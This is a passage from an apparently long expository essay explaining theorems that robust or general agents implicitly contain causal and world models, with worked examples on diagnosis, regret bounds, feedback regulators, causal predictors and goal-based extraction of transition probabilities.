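The remaining difficulty is that many ancestors affect the utility only through other variables. The proof deals with these by working backwards from the utility. Suppose that illness depends on exposure to a virus, V, and that the assistant can see neither. The outsider first finds, by the method above, that 90% of unexposed people and 20% of exposed people are well. Then she leaves V and Y alone, hides X, and mixes this undisturbed environment with do(Y = 1). The assistant switches at q = 0.909, so 55% of people are normally well. If v is the proportion of people who are unexposed,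 then

0.9v + 0.2(1 − v) = 0.55, so v = 0.5

The outsider has now learned how common exposure is, using only the assistant's guesses about whether people are ill. If exposure depends on whether somebody works in a hospital, she can fix that variable at each of its values, find v again each time, and see that v changes.

In the paper's notation, C₁ is a parent of the utility, C₂ is a parent of C₁, and so on back to Cₖ. Suppose the outsider already knows the probabilities for C₁ to Cₖ₋₁. She fixes every variable that is not on this path. She also applies a local intervention to Cₖ that leaves one value, c′, as it is and sends all the others to a single value c″, so that only one probability remains unknown. If Qₖ is the difference in expected utility that she gets from the switch, then

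P(c′ | pa) = (Qₖ − β(c″)) / (β(c′) − β(c″))

where β(c) is the difference in expected utility between the same two options when Cₖ has the value c. She can calculate β from the probabilities that she already knows. For exposure, the advantage of "ill" over "well" is −0.8 among the unexposed, 0.6 among the exposed and −0.1 overall, and the formula gives −0.7/−1.4 = 0.5 as before. Repeating this for every path, every value and every setting of the other variables recovers the whole model. For variables that affect the utility only through what the agent sees, such as painkiller use when Y → X, the outsider leaves the relevant observation visible, as in the last two rows of the table.

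### Why "almost all"

The formula fails if β(c′) = β(c″), because it then divides by zero. This happens when a variable makes no difference to which option is better, or when several influences cancel out exactly. In either case, the task's probabilities and utilities must satisfy a polynomial equation. The solutions of a non-trivial polynomial equation have no volume, just as a curve has no area. The tasks for which the theorem fails therefore form a set of measure zero, like the exceptions to the causal hierarchy theorem.

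Richens and Everitt illustrate the exception with a chain X → Y → U. Y follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance X, and the utility is U = D + Y. Changing X makes the utility more or less variable but leaves its average alone. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has no reason to respond, and its decisions reveal nothing about X. (The example also breaks the assumption of domain dependence, because the largest available D is always best.)

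Such exceptions also exist in tasks that satisfy both assumptions. Suppose a hospital gives the assistant a utility of 1 for a correct diagnosis plus a bonus of 1 whenever the sun shines. Sunshine is now an ancestor of the utility, but it adds the same amount whatever the assistant says, so no switching point depends on it. A utility like this has probability zero in a random draw, but people choose utility functions deliberately and might well choose this one, so exceptions may be more common in practice than "almost all" suggests. The assistant can still diagnose perfectly without knowing how often the sun shines.

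### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent has zero regret. Theorem 2 assumes only that the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, and the outsider can then recover an approximate causal model. Each probability in the model is wrong by at most γ(δ). This bound is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

In the painkiller example with X → Y, the mixture of do(X = 0) and do(Y = 1) makes the patient well with probability 0.8q, so one guess is better than the other by |1.6q − 1|. An assistant with a regret of up to 0.05 may make the worse guess whenever this difference is 0.05 or less, so it can switch guesses anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656. Putting these values into 1/(2q) gives estimates between 0.76 and 0.84, around the true value of 0.8. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles the width of this range, with estimates between 0.73 and 0.89.

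In general, the observed switch can be off by a proportion of at most δ/Δ₀ in either direction, and the resulting estimate Q̃ of the utility difference satisfies

|Q̃ − Q| ≤ δ(1 − Q/Δ₀) + terms of order δ²

In the example, this is 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08. If two probabilities add up to 1, an error of 0.08 in their difference is an error of 0.04 in each.

The outsider doesn't know where in the permitted range the switch has fallen. If she observes it at 0.60, she estimates the probability at 0.83, but she can be certain only that it lies between about 0.79 and 0.88. This uncertainty can make her miss weak influences. Suppose that painkillers did cause illness, but only slightly, reducing the chance of being well from 0.57 to 0.53. Even if both switches fell in exactly the right places, she could narrow these probabilities only to 0.54–0.60 and 0.50–0.56. Because the intervals overlap, the apparent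 effect could be due to the assistant's mistakes, so she leaves the arrow out. If she does this whenever the intervals overlap, she never adds an arrow that isn't there, and she misses only influences comparable in size to the regret.

Errors also build up along a path, because the calculation for each variable uses the estimates for those closer to the utility. They grow much more when one variable has only a weak effect on the next. In the virus example, with a regret of 0.05, the estimated proportion of people who are normally well can be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.58. Since exposure has a large effect on illness, an outsider who knows that effect exactly can still place the proportion of unexposed people between 0.46 and 0.54. If instead 56% of unexposed people and 54% of exposed people were well, the same range would be compatible with any proportion from 0 to 1. The error does grow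 linearly when regret is small enough, but the theorem doesn't give a single threshold that works in every environment.

*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a blog post, lists three further assumptions that the proof of Theorem 2 seems to make without stating them. The first is that the imperfect agent never chooses at random. The second is that its regret is at most δ for each possible observation, not only on average. The third is that, as q increases, it changes its choices in the same order as an optimal agent, only slightly earlier or later, without going back and forth.

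For decisions between two options, none of these seems essential:

- If the assistant goes back and forth without choosing at random, it can do so only between 0.594 and 0.656, where either guess is permitted. The proportion of random draws for which it says "ill" must still lie in that range.
- An assistant that chooses at random can make occasional mistakes anywhere. But it can make the worse guess more than half of the time only where the two guesses differ by less than 0.10. The guess that it makes most often must therefore change somewhere between 0.5625 and 0.6875, which is twice the original range.
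- Average regret is the sum of the regret for each observation, weighted by how likely that observation is. No single term can exceed the total, and the bound that Richens and Everitt eventually use requires nothing more than this.

With many options the pattern of near-optimal choices can be more complicated, and the proof does not deal with it.

A more important restriction is that regret must be low under every shift in the family. An agent that does very well under 99% of shifts and badly under the rest doesn't satisfy the condition. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which proves related results for random policies and average regret, describes this worst-case condition as much stronger than a condition on the average.

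### A simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had two binary hidden variables, X and Y, and a decision with two options. They chose the utility function, the probabilities and the direction of the arrow (X → Y or Y → X) at random. They calculated the best decision under each shift instead of training an agent, and had the simulated agent choose at random whenever the worse option was still within the regret bound. They then used a program to try to recover the arrow's direction and the probabilities from the agent's decisions alone.

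They measured regret relative to the difference in expected utility between the two options before any shift. When the bound was 30% of this difference, the program still found the right arrow in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Error rates appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret, which is better than the worst case allowed by Theorem 2. In a few runs, sampling error led to impossible probabilities, such as negative ones, and the researchers replaced these results with random guesses.

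This is encouraging, because an agent that falls 30% short would not normally count as robust. However, the program only had to choose between two graphs, with no long paths along which errors could build up. The agent's decisions were also calculated from the true model, so the simulation tests the extraction method but provides no evidence about whether training produces agents robust enough for the method to work.

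### From the model back to decisions

Theorem 3 is the converse of Theorem 2: having a causal model is enough to make good decisions under shifts. Anyone who has the model, with all common causes included, can calculate an optimal policy for any shift that replaces one variable's mechanism with another without creating a loop. This includes shifts that are not local, such as a new rule that only patients with a fever may have painkillers. They change the relevant factors in the network, calculate the expected utility of each option, and choose the best. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small amount ε, the resulting regret grows linearly with ε.

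Conversely, a causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any utility that depends on the same variables. Suppose an employer is deciding when to grant sick leave, and values a day's leave at +1 if the worker is ill and −3 if she is well. Leave is worthwhile only if the chance of illness is above 75%. If painkillers cause the illness and everyone takes them, the chance is 70%, so the employer should refuse even though the assistant would diagnose "ill". The employer could work this out by extracting the causal model from the diagnoses and applying it to the new task. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could help to explain how training on narrow objectives leads to general competence. That explanation also requires the agent itself to use the information for the new task, which the theorems do not establish.

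### Why the result is surprising

By Theorem 1, an optimal policy contains every causal relation among the utility's ancestors, including relations between variables that the agent never observes. This is surprising because the policy depends only on which option has the highest expected utility.

Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who decides whether to give patients a painkiller. The drug's benefit depends on which of two diseases a patient has, and nobody can test for either disease directly. As researchers intervene on the diseases, the doctor adjusts her prescriptions, perhaps by trial and error. The researchers can work out from these adjustments how common each disease is and whether one causes the other, without asking the doctor, who may never have considered either question.

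In terms of Pearl's hierarchy, an agent's decisions for a single task under all local shifts are enough to answer every question about interventions on the variables that matter to the task. This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observations are almost never enough, because an optimal decision under do(X = 0) already contains information about the effect of an intervention. That information is partial, since it identifies only the best option, and the new result is that it is sufficient when it covers enough shifts.

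Together, the two results limit what any training method can achieve. Suppose some method could turn the painkiller survey into an assistant with no regret under any shift. The outsider could then extract the direction of causation from the assistant, so the survey would have determined that direction, which is impossible without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new environments. Additional data could solve the causal discovery problem, such as records of painkiller use, without diagnoses, from a town where an outbreak has made more people ill. If painkiller use has risen there, illness must lead to painkiller use.

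This also partly answers the objection that neural networks might adapt through inductive biases unrelated to causation. A bias could fill the gap left by the survey only if it led to the right decisions across the whole family of shifts. An outsider could then recover the correct arrow from those decisions, so the bias would in effect have supplied the missing causal information.

Much of the theorem's power comes from the size of that family. With n variables of two values each, finding how every variable responds to every setting of the others takes up to n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ switching points. That is four for the painkiller example, 5,120 for ten variables and more than ten million for twenty. Each switching point requires several questions, and the agent must have low regret on all of them. An agent that met this condition exactly could already answer a very large number of questions about interventions,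 so it is less surprising that its answers contain a causal model.

The theorem also assumes that the outsider has unlimited access to the agent's exact policy. With a real agent, she would usually see only one action at a time, and if the agent sometimes chose at random, she would have to repeat each question. Levine's list of open problems includes proving how many such experiments are needed to recover the graph and its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on the agent's regret. He proposes starting with environments with only two variables.

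## Ways of adapting that need less than a full causal model

Richens and Everitt's theorems describe an agent that chooses well immediately, under every local shift, in a task where its decision cannot influence anything else that affects how well it does. Few real systems meet all these conditions. Bacteria, steam engines and most trained predictors cope with only some changes or take time to adjust, and they can manage with less than a causal model of their surroundings.

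### Correcting errors without foreseeing them

Rodney Brooks built machines to support his claim that a robot can act well without representing the world, by using the world itself as its model. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991) he described robots made of layers, each of which links sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer moves it away from nearby objects, the next makes it wander, and a third steers it towards distant places. No layer builds a map for the others to use. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert kept no record of its surroundings, so it had nothing to correct if somebody moved a desk or put a can in its hand.

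A step in Richens and Everitt's proof shows when this advice works perfectly. If an agent observes everything that the utility depends on, apart from its own decision, its best choice depends only on what it observes, and changes in the environment's probabilities make no difference. A medical assistant with a perfect blood test for the illness could ignore painkillers and viruses. The theorem excludes such tasks by assuming domain dependence. Even in these tasks, the agent needs to know how to act on its observations. Herbert's designers supplied that knowledge when they connected the beam to the hand, though the beam does not distinguish an empty can from a full cup of coffee.

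The philosopher Tim van Gelder used an older machine to make a similar case in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a fairly steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the rising arms close the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and open the valve. At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

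cos θ = g / (lΩ²)

where l is the length of the arms, Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With half-metre arms, the angle is about 60° at one turn per second and about 66° at a speed 10% higher.

Van Gelder contrasted this device with a computer that would measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate how far to move the valve. He argued that the arm angle does not represent the speed, because each continuously influences the other and the two correspond only when the speed is steady. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, and that the valve mechanism uses it as such. But even if Bechtel is right, the governor represents only the engine's current speed. It responds in the same way whether the engine has slowed because of a heavier load or because the boiler has lost pressure.

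The governor does rely on the fact that closing the valve slows the engine. Its builder used this fact when linking the arms to the valve. If the linkage were reversed, the engine would run faster and faster. The governor also leaves a small error in the engine's speed. Under a permanently heavier load, the valve has to stay further open, so the arms have to stay lower and the engine has to run slower. The internal model principle concerns perfect regulation, so it doesn't require the governor to contain a model.

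Bacteria regulate one thing more precisely. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises, it tumbles less and so keeps going. If the concentration then stays at the higher level, tumbling gradually returns to its usual rate, which leaves the bacterium ready to respond to the next rise. A simplified description uses the background level of the chemical, c, the number of methyl groups attached to the cell's receptors, m, and the receptors' activity, a, which triggers tumbles:

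a = m − c, dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

If c jumps from 2 to 5, activity falls by 3 and the bacterium tumbles less. For any positive value of k, methyl groups then build up until activity returns to a₀, when m has risen by 3, the same amount as c.

In 2000 Yi, Huang, Simon and Doyle showed that this is integral feedback, the same arrangement as a heater with an integrator. Since m settles at a different value for each background level, the methyl groups embody a model of the disturbance, as the internal model principle requires. This counts against using bacteria as proof that adaptation needs no model. However, the methyl groups contain no information about what the chemical does for the cell. The biochemist Julius Adler found in the 1960s that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot digest. A bacterium given one of these in place of its food would starve, but it would still adapt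 perfectly to each new background level.

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that many organisms thrive in their niches with only a limited ability to form and reason with an internal model. Such models benefit humans more because humans solve many different kinds of problem, but even human models are approximate.

The 2024 theorem does not cover feedback systems, because they make errors before correcting them and fail under shifts that reverse the effect of their actions. Sensing a change is not enough to exempt them. Richens and Everitt note that the theorem also applies to an agent that works out the shift from its observations, if it still meets the regret bound under every shift.

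### Learning again after the change

A system that fails after a shift can also relearn the task. In what Bareinboim and colleagues call *online learning*, an agent tries out policies in the actual environment and observes the outcomes. An agent that learns this way does not have to adapt zero-shot.

Suppose a hospital puts everyone on painkillers, and a laboratory later reports whether each patient was ill. The medical assistant doesn't know whether painkillers cause the illness, in which case 70% of patients will now be ill, or the illness causes painkiller use, in which case 45% will be. After 20 results, it could start answering "ill" for every patient if at least 12 of the 20 were ill, and "well" otherwise. It would settle on the better answer about 89% of the time in the first case and 87% in the second, without having assumed anything beforehand about the direction of causation. But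 it would make some wrong diagnoses while it learned, and would have to learn again after the next change.

The theorem still has something to say about this kind of adaptation, but about the data and not the agent. Let 𝒟_S be the data from the original environment and 𝒟_σ whatever data the learner gets from the environment changed by σ. A transfer-learning method takes these data and returns a policy for the changed environment. If its policies have low regret for every local shift, then by the argument already made for the painkiller survey, the combined data

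𝒟_S ∪ {𝒟_σ : σ is any shift in the family}

must be enough to identify an approximate causal model. The survey is the case in which the changed environments supply no data, so 𝒟_S has to be enough by itself.

If the learner sees outcomes after every shift, this condition is easy to meet, because the combined data amount to a complete set of experiments. But the learner never has to combine them. An assistant could erase its memory whenever it moved to a new ward and relearn the job from that ward's patients. It would know only one ward's regularities at a time, although someone who kept all the records could work out the causal model from them.

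### Predictors that work for some shifts

Third, an agent can need less than a full causal model if it faces fewer kinds of shift. *Invariant prediction* relies on the fact that the probability of a variable given its direct causes stays the same when somebody intervenes on other variables. This follows from the recipe for interventions, which leaves the factor P(y | pa_Y) unchanged. A predictor that uses only the direct causes of its target can therefore keep the same rule after such interventions.

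Suppose that exposure to a virus causes an illness and that the illness leads people to take painkillers. Half the population is exposed. Of the exposed, 60% are ill, compared with 20% of the unexposed. Ninety per cent of ill people and 10% of well people take painkillers (the numbers are invented). One predictor sees only exposure, so it says "ill" for exposed people and "well" for the rest. The other sees both variables, and it does best by following painkiller use. The table gives the proportion of correct diagnoses, and the last column is for an agent that sees both variables, knows the causal model and is told about the change:

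| Change | Exposure only | Both, rule unchanged | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Everyone takes painkillers | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Painkiller use is reversed | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Everyone is exposed | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The causal predictor never fails badly, but it has a regret of 0.20 both when nothing changes and when painkiller use is reversed. It is guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case error of any single fixed rule, provided that it includes all the target's direct causes and that the shifts can change the other variables by any amount but leave the target's own mechanism alone. The 2024 theorem instead requires low regret after each shift.

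The predictor therefore needs information about which variables directly cause its target and how the target depends on them, but not about how those causes influence each other or what the illness itself causes. If the virus mutates and makes exposed people ill more often, even this information will be out of date.

An agent can sometimes adapt without a full causal model if it knows what to ignore. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) describes an agent that pulls a lever to open a door. A light comes on when the door is open, but only the door affects the reward. The researchers trained three agents on a simple numerical version of this task: one without a model of the environment, one with an ordinary predictive model, and one that first tried to discover the causal graph. All three earned about 19 points per episode. When the light was fixed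 at one value, the causal agent's score stayed the same and the others lost one or two points. When the relation between door and light was reversed, the agent without a model fell to about 10 points and the one with the predictive model to about 1. The second agent did worse because it also used its mistaken belief that the light mattered when planning. An agent that could not see the light would have been unaffected by both changes, without any causal discovery.

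### Whether causal predictors generalise better in practice

The largest direct test gives little support to causal feature selection. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several populations or settings. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to select the features that almost certainly influence the target ("causal"). They also selected a broader set of features that plausibly do ("arguably causal"). For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 were arguably causal. For death in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 features were causal.

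They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and tested them in a new domain, such as a different racial group in the diabetes task. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than those that used only causal features, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal-only models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain. Adding effects of the target, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, improved accuracy in the new domain. Learning methods designed to find invariant relations did no better than standard methods trained on the causal features.

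Nastl and Hardt say this does not contradict the theory, because these datasets are unlikely to meet its assumptions. They think the theory's proponents now have to produce real datasets on which causal methods succeed.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that Nastl and Hardt's study did not really test causal generalisation. They point out that, in the study's plots for three of the tasks, many "causal" features were the ones whose relation to the target changed most between domains. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed. Since a true causal mechanism should be stable, they conclude that either some labels were wrong or unmeasured common causes interfered.

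They also generated artificial data from the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. A model that used everything did better when s stayed at 1, and a model that used only x did better when s became −1. If r has mean zero and is independent of x, the first model's extra squared error is proportional to (1 − s)² and the second's to s². Leaving out r therefore pays only if s falls below one half, which means that the relation has to lose more than half its strength. (As written, r enters the equation for y just as x does. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of dropping unstable features, whether or not they are causes.)

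The virus example has a similar threshold. If a hospital gives painkillers to a random fraction of people, the predictor that uses both variables still predicts better until that fraction reaches 40%. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features predict better only when the shift is strong. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example. A model of lung cancer risk with causal constraints has a larger error than an unconstrained one in the observational study used for training, but a smaller error in a clinical trial, where the features are related to each other differently.

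Real datasets rarely show this advantage. On six real datasets, *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) found that rules built from invariant features were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. Other work suggests why. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that when measurements of the causes are noisy, a predictor also gives weight to non-causal features, because they carry some of the information hidden by the noise. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, add that the available data often don't reveal which features are invariant, and that invariant features may predict the target poorly.

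Kostin and colleagues then ask when partial causal knowledge helps a learner that also has a few labelled examples from the new domain. In their illustration, a doctor who predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms moves to a population with a different skin tone. One symptom's relation to the disease has changed, and the other's may have. The doctor can use the labelled cases from the new population to choose between a predictor that uses only the causes and one that also uses the symptom whose relation may have changed.

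For linear prediction, they prove that the number of new examples needed to make this choice reliably grows like 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' errors. No method can improve on this rate. With Δ = 0.01, this means on the order of 100 examples, whereas comparing the candidates on held-out examples may take on the order of 10,000. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so causal knowledge is most useful after them. In favourable conditions, it reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε with d features from the order of d/ε to the order of d.

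These results suggest that predictors can handle many ordinary changes without separating causes from other correlates, because ordinary changes leave many non-causal regularities intact. The results don't count against the 2024 theorem, which is about low regret under every local shift. Most models in Nastl and Hardt's study lost accuracy in the new domain whichever features they used.

### When the best choice stays the same

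Some shifts require no causal knowledge because they don't change what the agent should do. For example, the employer grants sick leave only if the chance of illness is above 75%. In the original painkiller survey, a local intervention on painkiller use can never raise that chance above 70% for any group she can observe, whether painkillers cause the illness or the illness leads to painkiller use. If she faces only such interventions, she can refuse every request with zero regret, even if she doesn't know the causal direction. The medical assistant, whose threshold is 50%, faces the same interventions and does need to know the causal direction.

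How much an agent has to know therefore depends on its utility function as well as on its environment and the shifts it faces. The employer's task as a whole still satisfies domain dependence, because an epidemic that made everyone ill would change her best decision. She can do without a full causal model only because the shifts she faces, unlike the theorem's, do not include that epidemic. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller family of shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the whole model. The employer's refusals reveal nothing about the arrow.

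### Agents that act on their environment

The 2024 proof also leaves out agents whose decisions affect their environment, but Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension has made this gap less important. *General agents contain world models* (2025) also proves a related theorem for agents that pursue many goals in an environment they act on. An agent is therefore not exempt from such results just because it acts on its environment.

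Acting makes some causal knowledge easier to acquire. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, notes that if an agent sees the full state of its environment, and no hidden factor influences both its action and the outcome, then what usually follows an action is also what the action causes. With enough data, an ordinary model that predicts the next state from the present state and action will correctly predict the effects of the agent's own interventions. It doesn't need a graph of which state variables influence which, though such a graph should help with unfamiliar combinations of changes. With ten variables, there are 45 pairs that an agent could change at once but only ten mechanisms to learn, and an agent that has learned each mechanism separately can combine them.

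Madapathi tested this in simulated environments with 10 or 20 variables. A planner used a learned model to reject actions that would have unsafe consequences within three steps. A score of 0 meant it made as few unsafe choices as a planner with the true model, and 1 meant it made as many as a planner that assumed its actions had no effect. With 10 variables, the model with a learned causal graph scored 0.25 and the best model without one scored 0.31, a difference within the noise. The gap was wider, at 0.18 against 0.28, when the planner chose among actions that changed two variables at once, which never happened in training. It was also wider with 20 variables, at 0.41 against 0.53 for actions that changed one variable.

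These systems are small and artificial, and Madapathi has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, of a much larger safety improvement. Still, the results fit the theory. A model without causal structure performed almost as well on familiar actions, and the benefit of structure was clearest on new combinations of interventions, which the 2024 theorem also relies on.

### Being told what has changed

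The theorem assumes that the agent receives a description of each shift. One could object that this description gives the agent part of the causal model that the theorem is meant to prove necessary. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to known shifts is easier than adapting to unknown ones, because the agent can always ignore the description.

The reply is logically sound, but it covers few agents. Suppose the assistant can't see painkiller use, and that everybody is ill in one ward and well in another. An assistant that isn't told about the change has the same information in both wards. Whatever it does, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. An agent that isn't told about the shifts and can't detect them therefore cannot meet a strict regret bound over the whole family, and the theorem has no consequences for it. Such agents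 include bacteria and most predictors moved to a new population without warning.

For agents that are told what has changed, the objection fails with respect to the direction of causation. The message "everyone now takes painkillers" is the same whether painkillers cause illness or illness causes painkiller use, but the right diagnosis is "ill" in the first case and "well" in the second. The agent therefore needs information from outside the message to tell the two cases apart.

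The message does supply the variables, however, so an agent that receives it doesn't have to discover that painkiller use and illness can be changed independently. Madapathi's experiments suggest that this help is valuable. When his causal model had to learn its own variables from the observations, its score on the smaller environments worsened from 0.25 to 0.68. An ordinary model with the same encoder scored 0.33. Setting a learned variable did not correspond to setting the intended variable in the environment, so the model's graph was of little use to the planner.

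## Agents that pursue many goals in one environment

The theorems about shifts keep the task fixed and change the environment, but many agents face changing tasks in a fixed environment. A delivery robot, for example, works in the same building every day but gets a new errand each time. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt proved in 2025 that if an agent succeeds at enough different goals in one environment, an outsider can also compute a model of that environment from the agent's choices. The model is an approximate *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the agent's action.

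Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. The new theorem covers the remaining case, in which the outsider derives a model from a policy and the goals she has set.

The theorem shows that an agent's policy determines a world model. As Richens and colleagues say, it does not show that the agent uses that model, for example to plan. "Contain" is therefore a more accurate verb than "need" in the title listed in the conference proceedings, *General agents need world models*.

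### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment is a *controlled Markov process* with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ depends only on the present state s and the action a, and does not change over time. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. This last condition rules out irreversible mistakes, so the theorem does not cover a building where the robot can fall down a lift shaft and never get out.

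A simple goal consists of a set of desired states and actions and one of three deadlines: now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal requires the agent to achieve several simple goals in order. A composite goal gives the agent a choice of sequences, and it has to complete only one. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot could deal with a broken machine by carrying out a three-step repair or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. This goal has a depth of three because the repair is the longer sequence.

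Richens and colleagues measure regret as a proportional loss in the probability of success. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n and every starting state,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

If the best policy would deal with the machine 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random, but it does not require the agent to have consistent preferences or to have learned in any particular way.

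### The error bound

For any such agent with n greater than 1, the outsider can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is √(0.42/90), or about 0.07. The estimate therefore lies between 0.23 and 0.37.

Greater depth can compensate for an agent's unreliability. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy (δ = 0.9), the bound rises to 0.20 at depth 101 but falls back to 0.07 at depth 901. For any failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the depth increases.

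The bound is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.001 and the original values of n and δ, the permitted error is nearly five times the probability. A robot could meet the theorem's conditions even if an observer couldn't tell from its choices whether it slips on the stairs once in a thousand trips or never. Richens and colleagues take this to mean that agents with limited horizons need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

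They also conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, one that avoids learning how the environment works. The theorem supports this as a claim about information, because if the available data do not determine how the environment behaves, no training method can produce from them an agent that is certain to meet the bound. But it doesn't show which method acquires the information most efficiently. A method that never explicitly predicts a state could still be the easiest way to train an agent whose choices contain the model.

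### How choices reveal a probability

Imagine that the robot is in a corridor beside a stiff door, and that each time it pushes the door it gets through with probability 0.3. An outsider can find this number without watching a single push. She gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- flash a light, then push the door ten times, returning to the corridor whenever it gets through, and get through *at most k* times;
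- sound a horn, then do the same, and get through *more than k* times.

The robot's first action commits it to one alternative, because once it flashes the light it can no longer satisfy the second. The outsider notes whether the robot flashes or hoots, and could then switch it off.

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, because the robot has to be at the door and push, and then be on the required side at the next step. The opening signal adds one more, so a goal with m attempts has depth n = 2m + 1. Ten attempts give a depth of 21, and the depth of 101 in the earlier calculation corresponds to 50 attempts.

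The rest of the building doesn't affect the answer. The robot can always find its way back to the door eventually, and the goal has no time limit, so only the pushes are uncertain. The proof makes this precise by imagining an extra action that returns the robot to the door instantly. An extra option can never lower the best possible chance of success, and a robot that walks back does just as well as one that uses it. The chance of exactly r successes is therefore the ordinary binomial probability:

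P(r successes) = m! / (r!(m − r)!) × Pʳ(1 − P)ᵐ⁻ʳ

For ten attempts and P = 0.3, this gives:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Horn |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Horn |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Horn |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Light |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Light |

As the outsider raises k, the robot changes sides at k = 3, so she estimates the probability as 3/10. An optimal robot would change sides there only if the true value were between about 0.26 and 0.36. The published algorithm uses (k − ½)/m, which gives 0.25 here, but the difference disappears as the number of attempts grows. Here the outsider changes the goal until the agent switches, whereas in the 2024 method she changes the mixture of interventions.

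A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the worse side only if that side's chance of success is at least 90% of the better side's. The two chances are not that close in any row, so this robot must also change sides at 3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could change at 2, 3 or 4, which would give estimates of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

In general, if X is the number of successes and the agent changes sides at k, then P(X ≤ k) and P(X ≥ k) must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For a perfect agent this is one half, so k is the median of X. For an imperfect agent, a standard inequality (the one-sided Chebyshev inequality) limits how far k can be from the average mP:

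|k − mP| ≤ √( mP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) )

Dividing by m and substituting m = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem.

This also explains why even unreliable agents reveal so much at great depth. Over 1,000 attempts, the robot will get through the door close to 300 times. The chance of getting through at most 250 times is about 0.03%, so a robot that chose that side would almost certainly fail. A robot with a failure rate of 0.9 must change sides somewhere between 281 and 319, which determines the probability to within 0.02.

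The proof requires success only at a small set of goals like these for each transition, not at every goal of depth n. But these goals are elaborate, and the one for ten attempts, written out in full, includes all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or cannot see the whole state.

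### An experiment with agents that break the rules

A real agent might do very well on most goals of a given depth but always fail at a few. Its worst-case failure rate would then be 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Richens and colleagues tested whether extraction still works in that case. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

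The questions were simpler than those in the proof. The outsider first finds out whether success or failure is more likely at a single attempt, and then compares a long run of the likelier outcome with a short run of the other. At the stiff door, ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.028. Two successes in a row have a probability of 0.09, and three have 0.027. The robot therefore prefers two successes to ten failures, but ten failures to three successes. Placing the tie halfway, at 2.5 successes, gives the equation

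P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10

which has the solution P ≈ 0.28.

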